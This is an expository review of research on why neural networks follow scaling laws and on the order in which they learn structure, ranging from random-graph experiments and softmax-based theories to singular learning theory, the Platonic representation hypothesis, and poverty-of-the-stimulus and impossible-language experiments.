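Theories of scaling laws often assume that a power law in the loss must come from a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested this by training transformers on data without a power law. They built a graph of 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges by joining pairs of nodes at random, which gave each node about 13 neighbours on average. The training text was the list of nodes visited by a random walk that chose each neighbour with equal probability. The number of neighbours per node stayed close to the average, and correlations along the walk decayed exponentially with distance, so neither followed a power law.

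Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node on a graph, using data that contained no power law. As the data grew, the excess loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 0.75. The best exponential fit had a squared error about 24 times as large. They then tried a graph of similar size in which a few nodes had very many neighbours, so that the data did contain a power law. The exponent barely changed, at 0.74.

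The exponent differed for other random graphs. It was 0.68 for one with about 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, and 1.36 for one with 50,000 nodes and 2 million edges. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their fits depend on which part of the learning curve they include, so these numbers are less precise than they look.

Simple counting also produces a power law. If a learner knows that only the current node matters, it can record how often each neighbour comes next and use those frequencies as its predictions. For a node with k neighbours that occurs N times in the data, the expected excess loss is about (k − 1)/(2N). Averaging over a graph with E edges and V nodes gives

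excess loss ≈ (2E − V)/(2P).

For the first graph, this excess is about 49,000/P, or 0.05 nats at a million tokens and 0.005 at ten million. The exponent is 1 and comes entirely from sampling error. The transformers' exponent was lower, at 0.75, although the task only required learning a table of probabilities, so some of the slope came from the learner and its training.

### Simplifying English step by step

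Barkeshli and colleagues also made a series of artificial languages that increasingly resembled English. The simplest reproduced only how often one token follows another in a large collection of educational web pages. The next two consisted of text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on those pages. They then trained new two-layer transformers on each language and on the original pages. The table gives average exponents for the same training set-up and the estimated uncertainty per token.

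| Training text | Uncertainty, in nats | Exponent for data | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of adjacent tokens only | 5.40 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Original web pages | 3.18 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The exponent for model size was half as large for the web pages as for the simplest language. The exponent for data changed much less, by hardly more than it varied between models of different sizes. In another training setup, the data exponent for the web pages was 0.51.

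This result is some evidence against the idea that models learn natural text by extending their horizon. In the simplest language, only the previous token matters, so there is no horizon to extend. If longer context determined how fast models learn English, removing it should have changed the exponent for data considerably. However, two different causes can produce similar exponents, and these models could use at most 50 tokens of context. The experiment also didn't measure β and γ for each language, so it doesn't test the formula directly.

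### How far the results conflict

The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues doesn't apply to the random walks, so the walks don't contradict it. Given the current node, earlier nodes add no information about the next one, so the conditional entropy reaches its minimum after one token. All the learning takes place within the horizon, in the part of the process that Cagnetta and colleagues assume is fast.

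The random-walk results do show that a power law in the loss is not evidence of a power law in the text, or of any hierarchy behind it. The case for γ/(2β) therefore has to rest on its more specific predictions, which are the value of the exponent for each corpus and the rescaling of the learning curves for different context lengths. Random graphs offer no alternative explanation for those.

The disagreement about the exponent for natural text is more serious. Barkeshli and colleagues found values between 0.4 and 0.5, more than twice those of Cagnetta and colleagues. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 reported 0.28, and a later analysis of the same data found 0.37.

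One likely reason is the treatment of the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of data can remove. Suppose the loss is 1.8 + 2x^(−0.4), where x is the amount of data. As x grows from 1 to 10, the loss falls from 3.8 to about 2.6. Fitting a pure power law to those two values, without the constant 1.8, gives an exponent of 0.17 instead of 0.4. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the constant nearly halved the exponent for model size in the Pythia models. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) object in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored the irreducible loss in their data analysis.

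The objection weakens the extrapolation more than it weakens the test. Cagnetta and colleagues left the constant out of both their estimate of γ and their fits to the learning curves. If the loss equals the conditional entropy at the horizon, the two slopes should still match over the measured range, because both curves flatten together. The match is therefore evidence of a link between data and usable context. But 0.185 may hold only over that range, in which case the estimates of the effect of ten or a hundred times as much data are unreliable.

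### An exponent of one-third

A rival theory attributes the exponent to the network. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, start from the softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model has to push the scores far apart. If the correct probabilities are much more concentrated than the model's, most of the remaining loss comes from contexts where the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores. These contexts become rarer as the scores spread out, so the loss is proportional to 1/s, where s is the typical spread of the scores.

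The slope of 1/s is −1/s², so gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to 1/s². It follows that s³ grows in proportion to training time t, and therefore

s ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ t^(−1/3).

The derivation requires peaked probabilities and some cases where the top options are nearly tied, but it doesn't require a power law in the data. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore extended it to the softmax inside attention layers, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets. In the Pythia models, they found that the scores in some attention heads kept growing at about the predicted rate late in training, but the scores at the output did not.

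In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages. Text statistics would set the exponent early on, while the model's probabilities are still fairly flat. As those probabilities sharpen, the softmax would set the exponent instead, though the text would still affect the size of the loss.

The theories also describe training under different limits. Cagnetta and colleagues trained most of their models on the same text 8 to 20 times, choosing the settings that gave the lowest loss, so the amount of text was the limit. The one-third law describes how quickly training progresses when the number of steps is the limit. In a single pass through fresh text, steps and data increase together, so a learning curve can't show which one is the limit. Liu and Gore obtained exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models, close to one-third,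 but they used checkpoints from ordinary training runs, where steps and data increase together.

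## The order in which structure appears during training

A loss curve shows how fast a network improves, but not which patterns it has learned at each point. Researchers find that out by saving copies of the network during training and testing each copy. The order in which structure appears is evidence about its source, because the competing views predict different orders. If training recovers patterns in the corpus statistics, the network should learn the strongest patterns first. In the hierarchical view, it should learn short phrases before the longer phrases that contain them. If the learning procedure matters, two networks could learn the same patterns from the same data in different orders.

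### Why strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, calculated exactly the order in which structure appears in one very simple kind of network. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to predict its properties, such as flying. It has two layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. The table of items and properties is a sum of patterns. Each pattern links a group of items to a group of properties and has a strength s.

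If training starts from small random weights, uses a squared-error loss and takes small steps, the network learns each pattern independently. The pattern's strength in the network, a, grows as

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is its starting value and τ sets the unit of time. The curve is S-shaped. Every pattern has to pass through both layers, and the correction to one layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so growth is very slow while both are close to zero. It speeds up as the weights grow and levels off as a approaches s.

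An imaginary data set contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Eight properties are +1 for both animals and −1 for both plants. A ninth is +1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants. The strength of a pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is √32 for animals against plants and √2 for canary against salmon. In suitable units, these strengths are 4 and 1. The table gives the share of each pattern learned by time t, for a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1. The last column is for a network with a single layer of weights.

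| Time | Animals against plants (s = 4) | Canary against salmon (s = 1) | Either pattern, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 86% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 6 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

At time 2, the two-layer network separates animals from plants almost perfectly but represents the canary and the salmon almost identically. As with word embeddings, the network learns stronger patterns faster. The first pattern takes about 2.1 units of time to learn, and the second takes about 6.9.

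A network can make temporary mistakes because it learns some patterns before others. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, the network's prediction that salmon can fly first strengthens and then weakens, because the network learns what animals have in common before it learns how they differ. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to young children's belief that worms have bones.

A network learns the strongest distinctions in its data first. These are usually the distinctions between broad categories, because broad categories cover more items and properties. Saxe and colleagues also constructed data in which the members of a broad category differ so sharply that the finer distinctions are stronger, and the network learns those first.

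The one-layer network learns from the same table and ends with the same predictions, but it learns both patterns at the same rate, so the data alone don't determine the order. With a second layer and small random initial weights, the network learns the patterns one after another, in an order that depends on their strengths in the data.

### From single words to longer sequences

Language models are nonlinear and train on a different loss, so this calculation doesn't cover them. Researchers have instead compared them with n-gram models, which predict from counts of short sequences. A unigram model uses only how common each token is, a bigram model also uses the previous token, and so on.

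In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues generated nonsense text with unigram and bigram models and measured how well copies of the Pythia models saved during training predicted it. The Pythia models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their loss on the nonsense text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigrams and then for bigrams. It rose until about step 1,000, probably because the models had begun to rely on patterns that the text lacked.

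After that, the loss fell again in the larger models. Early in training, they predicted the end of a nonsense passage no better than the middle, but later their predictions improved as the passage went on. They had apparently learned to identify the kind of text from the passage itself.

The same researchers ran a more direct test on image classifiers. They altered the pictures in one class so that their pixels had the same averages and pairwise correlations as those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of classifier assigned over 40 per cent of the altered pictures to the second class; guessing would have assigned 10 per cent. Such edits had much less effect later in training. The classifiers' early reliance on simple statistics faded, as did the grouping by shared attributes that Zhao and colleagues observed.

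For text, Belrose and colleagues tested only unigrams and bigrams. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen extended the comparison to sequences of five words, using 1,418 saved copies of models. For each copy, they compared the probabilities it gave to tens of thousands of words with those from n-gram counts of its own training data. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities peaked first for single words, then pairs, then longer sequences. This happened in transformers and in two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV. When all three trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards.

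This agreement suggests the order comes mainly from the text, or from something these designs share. All of them have several layers and train by gradient descent, so the comparison doesn't separate the two possibilities.

Correlations with n-grams also need careful interpretation, because the probability of a word y after a word x has two parts:

ln P(y | x) = ln P(y) + PMI(x, y).

A model that has learned only how common y is already matches the first part. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured how well a simple regression could recover each part from the internal vectors of two models. Word frequency was the easiest to recover, and PMI was much harder to recover than the full bigram probability. A good match with bigrams may therefore come partly from frequency. But frequency can't explain why Michaelov and colleagues found that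 the match with single words got worse while the match with longer sequences improved.

An n-gram is an unbroken run of words, but many dependencies in text skip over words. To include these, *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) used copies of a Wikipedia corpus that preserved only interactions among a limited number of tokens, wherever they were in the passage. The limit depended on the depth of a special network in which n layers can represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, so one layer captures pairs and two capture triples.

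The researchers trained an ordinary transformer on the real corpus and tested it on the copies. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its loss fell at a similar rate on all of them. After about 60 passes, it stopped improving on the copies with only low-order interactions but continued to improve on those with higher-order ones, so what it was still learning involved more tokens at once.

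### Broad classes and short phrases

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a network learns general or particular patterns first. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott conclude in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* that transformers start with the most abstract patterns. Their artificial language has four classes of 40 words, M, N, P and Q, which always occur in that order. N, P and Q each divide into halves, and the halves of P and Q divide again into groups of ten. Words in each group of P occur only before words in the matching group of Q.

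The researchers trained a transformer with one layer and four-dimensional embeddings. Its embeddings for the words in P and Q formed two clusters by step 24,000, which split into halves by step 69,000 and into groups of ten by step 134,000. In a test at step 15,000, a model gave its 40 highest probabilities to the 40 words of Q. But it ranked some words from the wrong groups above words from the right one, although the wrong ones had never followed the test context in training.

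They also trained 100 models from different random starts and tracked the total probability that each gave to the correct class, half and group. The class came first, then the half, then the group. This measure could not have shown the reverse order, because the group is part of the half, which is part of the class, and a part can never have a higher total probability than the whole. The embeddings and the mixed-up ranking are better evidence for this order.

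The linear theory suggests that the large classes came first because there was the most evidence for them. They determine which words can follow one another at three points in the sentence: from M to N, from N to P and from P to Q. The halves matter at only two of these points, and the groups of ten at only one.

In September 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* that networks learn smaller structures before larger ones. In the language they studied, words from classes A and B form two structures, BAA and ABA. Words from class M occur near BAA, and words from class N occur near ABA. Both structures contain two A words and one B word, so a network can predict whether an M or N word occurs nearby only from the order of the three words.

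A transformer trained to fill in missing words had separated A from B by step 4,000, but it didn't fully separate M from N until about step 39,200. In a control language where every BAA became ABA, the network had still not separated M from N after 1.5 million steps. In tests on 100 models, the learning overlapped somewhat, because the models began to learn the surroundings of a structure before they had fully learned the structure.

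These results conflict only if "abstract", "broad" and "local" all refer to the same scale, and they don't.

| Research | What varies | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | How many items and properties a distinction covers | Broad categories, in most data |
| Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott | The number of words in a class | Large classes |
| Belrose and colleagues, Michaelov and colleagues | The length of a sequence | Short sequences |
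| Random hierarchy model | The height of a hidden symbol in the tree | Symbols just above the tokens |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | A structure and the context it occurs in | The structure |

The size of a class of words and the length of a phrase can vary independently. The pattern "an adjective often comes before a noun" is broad because it covers thousands of words, but short because it involves only two at a time. A network could learn this pattern early, then learn finer distinctions, such as that tea is "strong" but rain is "heavy", and longer patterns, such as that the adjective and noun together can be the subject of a sentence.

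Both orders also fit the rule that networks learn the strongest patterns first. Large classes combine evidence from many words, and in the random hierarchy model the correlations between tokens weaken with every level of the tree that separates them. Larger structures also come later because a network can't learn where a structure occurs until it has at least partly recognised it.

If the order of learning depends on the strength of the evidence for each pattern, neither "broad first" nor "local first" is a general law. A network should learn a narrow pattern with strong evidence, such as "York" after "New", before a broad pattern with weak evidence. The two experiments on artificial languages don't test this, because in both the pattern learned first was also easier to detect.

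### When the parts improve together

Not every study finds a sequence. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small transformers on context-free grammars and measured their loss on each subgrammar, the set of strings that a particular symbol in the grammar can produce. They proved that a model's excess loss on the whole grammar is the sum of its excess losses on the subgrammars. In their experiments, the losses on all the subgrammars fell at the same time, whereas the random hierarchy model predicts separate steps.

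Schulz and colleagues point to two differences between the experiments. Their grammars allow recursion, unlike those of Cagnetta and Wyart, and their models predict every token instead of only the last. A model that predicts every token gets direct feedback on every phrase, however far it is from the end. This difference in training could be enough to remove the steps, but Schulz and colleagues leave a theory covering both cases to future work.

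The two groups also measured different things. A subgrammar's loss is an average over all its tokens, and averages can hide changes within the subgrammar. A model could improve on every subgrammar at once while using more and more context within each. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which a smooth overall loss curve hid sudden gains in particular skills until the researchers separated the loss by type of example.

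### Measuring complexity through the weights

All these studies look for a pattern chosen in advance. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a way to look for changes in a network without knowing what they will be, by measuring how precisely the weights have to be set.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the region of low loss around a minimum shrinks as the limit on the loss is tightened. Nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum occupy some volume, and when ε is very small, halving it divides that volume by 2^λ. For a single weight w with a loss of w², the allowed range is from −√ε to √ε. Halving ε divides its width by √2, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the loss is flatter near the minimum and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

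A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights do not increase the error. Each time the permitted error is halved, describing the weights takes λ more bits, because they have to be specified more precisely. The coefficient measures the complexity of a particular solution, and a network with many weights can have a low coefficient.

The theory also gives a reason to expect stages. For a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, the preferred solution after n examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

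nL + λ ln n,

where L is its loss. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.45 and a λ of 50. The simpler one wins until about 7,100 examples, and then the more accurate one takes over. More data can thus cause a sudden switch to a more complex solution. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, however, and the general connection between the two remains unclear.

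In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into periods at the points where the estimate levelled off, then checked what had changed in each period.

| Training steps | Change in loss, in nats | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
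|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which tokens follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | To look back at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | To continue repeated sequences |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No clear change |

The last two skills work together. An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier positions to take information from. Some heads learned to look at the previous token. Others, called induction heads, used the output of those heads to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared, an induction head can predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs" without relying on how often the two words occur together in the corpus.

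The first two stages match the n-gram results, although the researchers set the boundaries without using n-grams. More surprisingly, the measured complexity fell along with the loss in the third stage, so learning doesn't always make a solution more complex.

### How attention heads specialise

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same measure to individual attention heads and to particular kinds of text. The researchers varied the weights of one head at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed. The heads' complexity curves were similar early in training and then diverged. A clustering program grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched what the heads did. Heads that memorised many common sequences had higher coefficients than heads that carried out a simple procedure,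 such as matching brackets or continuing repetitions.

Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. To check whether that head had specialised, the researchers disabled each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these predictions involved more punctuation and special characters than for the other head.

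The researchers describe a leading hypothesis that such specialisation arises because structure in the data "imprints order" on the network. Code contains many repeated names and symbols, so a head that handles them well would reduce the loss. This hypothesis resembles the view that training recovers order already in the text, but it concerns how the network divides its work as well as what information it contains.

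The experiments support parts of this hypothesis. Disabling a head changes only the network, so it shows that the trained network relies on that head for certain predictions, but not that code in the training data caused the head to specialise. The two heads have the same design and were trained on the same text, so their different random starting weights, not the data, must explain why one became the code specialist instead of the other.

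The evidence about stages is weaker still. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other random starting weights, but they showed only that complexity and behaviour changed at about the same time. They call this suggestive and leave the question of cause to later work. The complexity estimates are also uncertain, because the method assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

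To find out whether code produced the specialised head, researchers would have to train the same network from the same random start on text without code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, considers controlled changes to the training data the strongest evidence about what the data cause, but notes that they are usually too expensive at realistic scales.

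## Changing the learner or the data while holding the other fixed

Training the same network on text without code would change the data but not the learner. Researchers can also train different networks on the same text. If very different networks develop the same representations, the text is the likely cause, but if the representations differ, the learner must have contributed something.

### One corpus, many random starts

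The smallest change to a learner is a new random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, the largest with 410 million parameters. Each copy had a different seed, which also determined the order of its training passages. Apart from some outliers, training followed much the same course in every copy.

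Models can improve at the same rate and still make different predictions. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely to come next, and one model gives "tea" a probability of 70 per cent while another gives it 30 per cent. Each model's loss is only 0.09 nats above the minimum, but the divergence between their predictions is 0.34 nats. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured this divergence for five seeds of each model and found four phases.

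| Training steps | What the models predict from | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely | Steady |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Context, for the first time | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Context, including repeated sequences | Rises slowly in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models became better predictors while growing less alike. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended up disagreeing about as much as they had at the start. The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they disagreed more after training than before it.

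When the text contains plenty of evidence, it largely determines the model's predictions, as we would expect if training recovers existing order, but the random seed matters more when evidence is thin. These results are only about predictions, though, and models with nearly the same predictions can have unrelated embeddings.

There is less evidence about the inside of the networks. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the attention heads of four small models respond to different tokens. The maps had the same large-scale shape for all four seeds, though one feature developed differently in two of them. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) measured how similar each layer of a network was to every other layer, and these patterns of similarity correlated above 0.99 across three seeds. However, two networks could share such a pattern and still encode words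 differently. These networks had also all trained on formal logic before training on any text.

### A common order for photographs

Larger changes to the learner are easier to study in image classifiers, which take less compute to train. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photograph collection ImageNet. They scored each photograph by the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over all of training, so photographs the networks learned early scored high.

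Scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 copies correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, which has a different design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, which makes nearly twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. The order of learning also stayed almost the same when the networks trained on different random portions of the collection.

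The photographs alone don't determine this order, because a different kind of learner can follow a different one. Hacohen and colleagues tried AdaBoost, which adds up many simple classifiers instead of training a network. On another photograph collection, its order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of a neural network. Neural networks also don't share an order on all data. 100 networks learned to classify artificial images of striped patches, which differed in angle and colour, in different orders. The same happened with points from two overlapping random clouds, and with photographs whose labels the researchers had shuffled.

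Hacohen and colleagues leave the reason open, but the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues suggests one. In their network, the stronger pattern, which separates animals from plants, is half learned at time 1.0, and the weaker one, which separates the canary from the salmon, at time 3.5. Multiplying the weaker pattern's starting value by ten moves its time only to 2.3, so the order stays the same. If both patterns were equally strong, the same change would decide which came first. Photographs may contain patterns of very unequal strength, while the artificial images contain many of about equal strength. If this explanation is right, the order comes from the data, but only for learners that pick up strong patterns first.

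### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much bolder proposal, that networks converge even when they train on different kinds of data, with image and text networks approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory, in which prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough learner infers the reality that produced them.

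Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend toward simple solutions, which rules out many alternatives. Convergence would come from the data and the tasks under the first reason, from the size of the learner under the second, and from its inductive bias under the third. Convergence alone would therefore not show which of the competing views is right.

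Huh and colleagues extend the mathematical argument about word2vec. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and a camera and a writer each record every event without loss. A learner trained to distinguish pairs of observations close together in time from random pairs again matches the product of two observations' vectors to their PMI, apart from a constant. Because each event has exactly one picture and one description, two pictures have the same PMI as their two descriptions. The image learner and the text learner therefore arrive at the same table of products. To test this, Huh and colleagues computed one layout of colours from how often the colours occur together in photographs, and others from language models. The layouts were roughly alike, and close to how people perceive colours.

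Real captions leave out information. A caption may mention a red car but not its angle or the reflections on its bonnet. Huh and colleagues accept that the argument strictly holds only for one-to-one records, and that differences in information limit how similar the representations can become.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured convergence between vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, it listed the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and for the image's caption, the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the average share of image-caption pairs that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared pairs out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

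### Chance, size and a crowded gallery

Two re-tests from 2026 examine whether this agreement is real and how detailed it is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Take two sets of random vectors with no relation to each other, one with d numbers per example and the other with d′. Over n examples, the expected sum of the squared covariances between them is

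dd′/(n − 1),

which grows with the width of the networks. Depth also matters, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, so that they no longer matched their images, and repeating the whole analysis each time. They set the zero point at the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceeded. If that score is 0.5 and the score with the original pairing is 0.6, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

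The correction removed most of the apparent convergence in measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data. For one of these measures, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks become increasingly similar in which items they place close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

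*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how much even the overlap between neighbours shows. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other cars, which any two reasonable models would pick. With millions of images, a vision model can pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. For one pairing of a vision model with a language model, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew.

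When the researchers set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, so that it grew as the collection did, agreement between image and text models held steady. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories. Longer captions increased the agreement, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between models of the same kind. The most recent language models also did not continue the rising trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

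A comparison that Koepke and colleagues used as a baseline is more informative about the origin of structure in language models. Six language models from different families ranked the similarities among detailed captions in almost the same order, even within a single category of image, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This favours the view that the text determines the arrangement. The weaker agreement with vision models also fits this view, since captions and photographs have different statistics.

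But language models have a lot in common besides their text, including how they are trained. Some of the agreement could also come from the captions used in the test. Random transformers preserve much of the information about which tokens they receive, so two untrained networks might both rank captions with shared words as similar. Shuffling the captions can't correct for this, because it removes this source of agreement along with all the others. Comparing the six models with untrained copies of themselves would show how much of the agreement training produced.

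### The poverty of the stimulus

Changing the data while holding the learner fixed bears on a well-known argument in linguistics about how children learn grammar. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" by moving "is" to the front. A child could learn this as a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, or as a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the hierarchical rule gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

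Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear questions that distinguish the two rules, yet they don't make the mistake that the linear rule predicts. He concluded that children are born expecting grammar to work with phrases. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. In neural network terms, both rules fit the data equally well, so an inductive bias must determine which one is learned.

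In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) ran a version of this test on small transformers. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The networks were also trained to repeat statements unchanged, and the researchers varied only these statements. Some had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a pattern called centre embedding. Others had the clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

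The researchers trained networks from 50 random seeds on each dataset. All the networks answered ordinary questions perfectly. None of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule from data without centre-embedded statements, but most did when all the statements were centre-embedded. This is probably because, after "My unicorn who doesn't sing", a network has to connect "does" with "unicorn" across the clause in between. The most recent words don't reliably predict the verb, so the network benefits from tracking which verb belongs to which noun, and the hierarchical rule for questions uses the same information.

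A second test gave a similar result. The networks had to put "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The correct verb is "smiles", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun produces "smile". When only 5 per cent of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks matched the verb to the nearest noun. As that share rose towards half, most learned the correct rule.

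Chomsky concluded that children are born with an expectation about phrases because they don't hear the questions that would show them which rule is right. These networks never saw such questions either, and most of them learned the hierarchical rule from statements. So the absence of direct evidence is not enough to support his conclusion. Its defenders also have to show that the rest of what children hear contains too little indirect evidence.

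The result doesn't show how children learn. The networks trained for 300,000 steps on a vocabulary of 72 words, and in some of the experiments half of their training examples were statements chosen to favour one rule. Language models also need five to six orders of magnitude more text than people do, according to research cited in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025). An inborn bias could explain that difference, but so could everything else that children see, hear and do. The experiments therefore weaken the claim that no general-purpose learner could find the rule, but they leave open whether one could find it from the amount of speech a child hears.

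The training text does not always determine which rule a network learns. When a tenth of the statements had the clause at the end and the rest were centre-embedded, networks trained on the same data gave different results depending on the random seed. Some settled on the hierarchical rule and got every decisive question right, some settled on the linear rule and got every one wrong, and others switched back and forth throughout training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which uses the same test with various mixtures of sentences, also reports results that cluster around two outcomes.

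### Languages that no one speaks

In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two co-authors raised a different objection, that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". People easily learn languages whose rules refer to phrases, but no known language has a rule such as "put the marker four words after the verb". If a model learned both kinds of rule equally well, it would lack the bias that Chomsky attributes to people.

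In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2 from random weights on English and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words, and in others they placed grammatical markers a fixed distance after the verb. The models learned real English faster than they learned the altered versions.

Whether a higher loss on altered text reveals a bias in the learner depends on the alteration. Randomly shuffling the words of a ten-word sentence adds up to ln 10!, or about 15 nats, of uncertainty that no learner can remove. This raises the lowest achievable loss by up to 1.5 nats per word. A fixed reordering, such as reversing every sentence, adds no uncertainty because each original sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence. An observer with unlimited time would therefore predict both languages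 equally well overall. If GPT-2 does worse on the reversed language, the cause must be the way it learns.

Bowers (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, objects that the hardest languages in the experiment were random shuffles, and that the models learned several other impossible languages easily. The linguist Tim Hunter (2025) objects that the experiment never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules refer to phrases, the contrast that matters most to Chomsky. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the languages by how impossible they are arbitrary, because no linguistic measure supports it.

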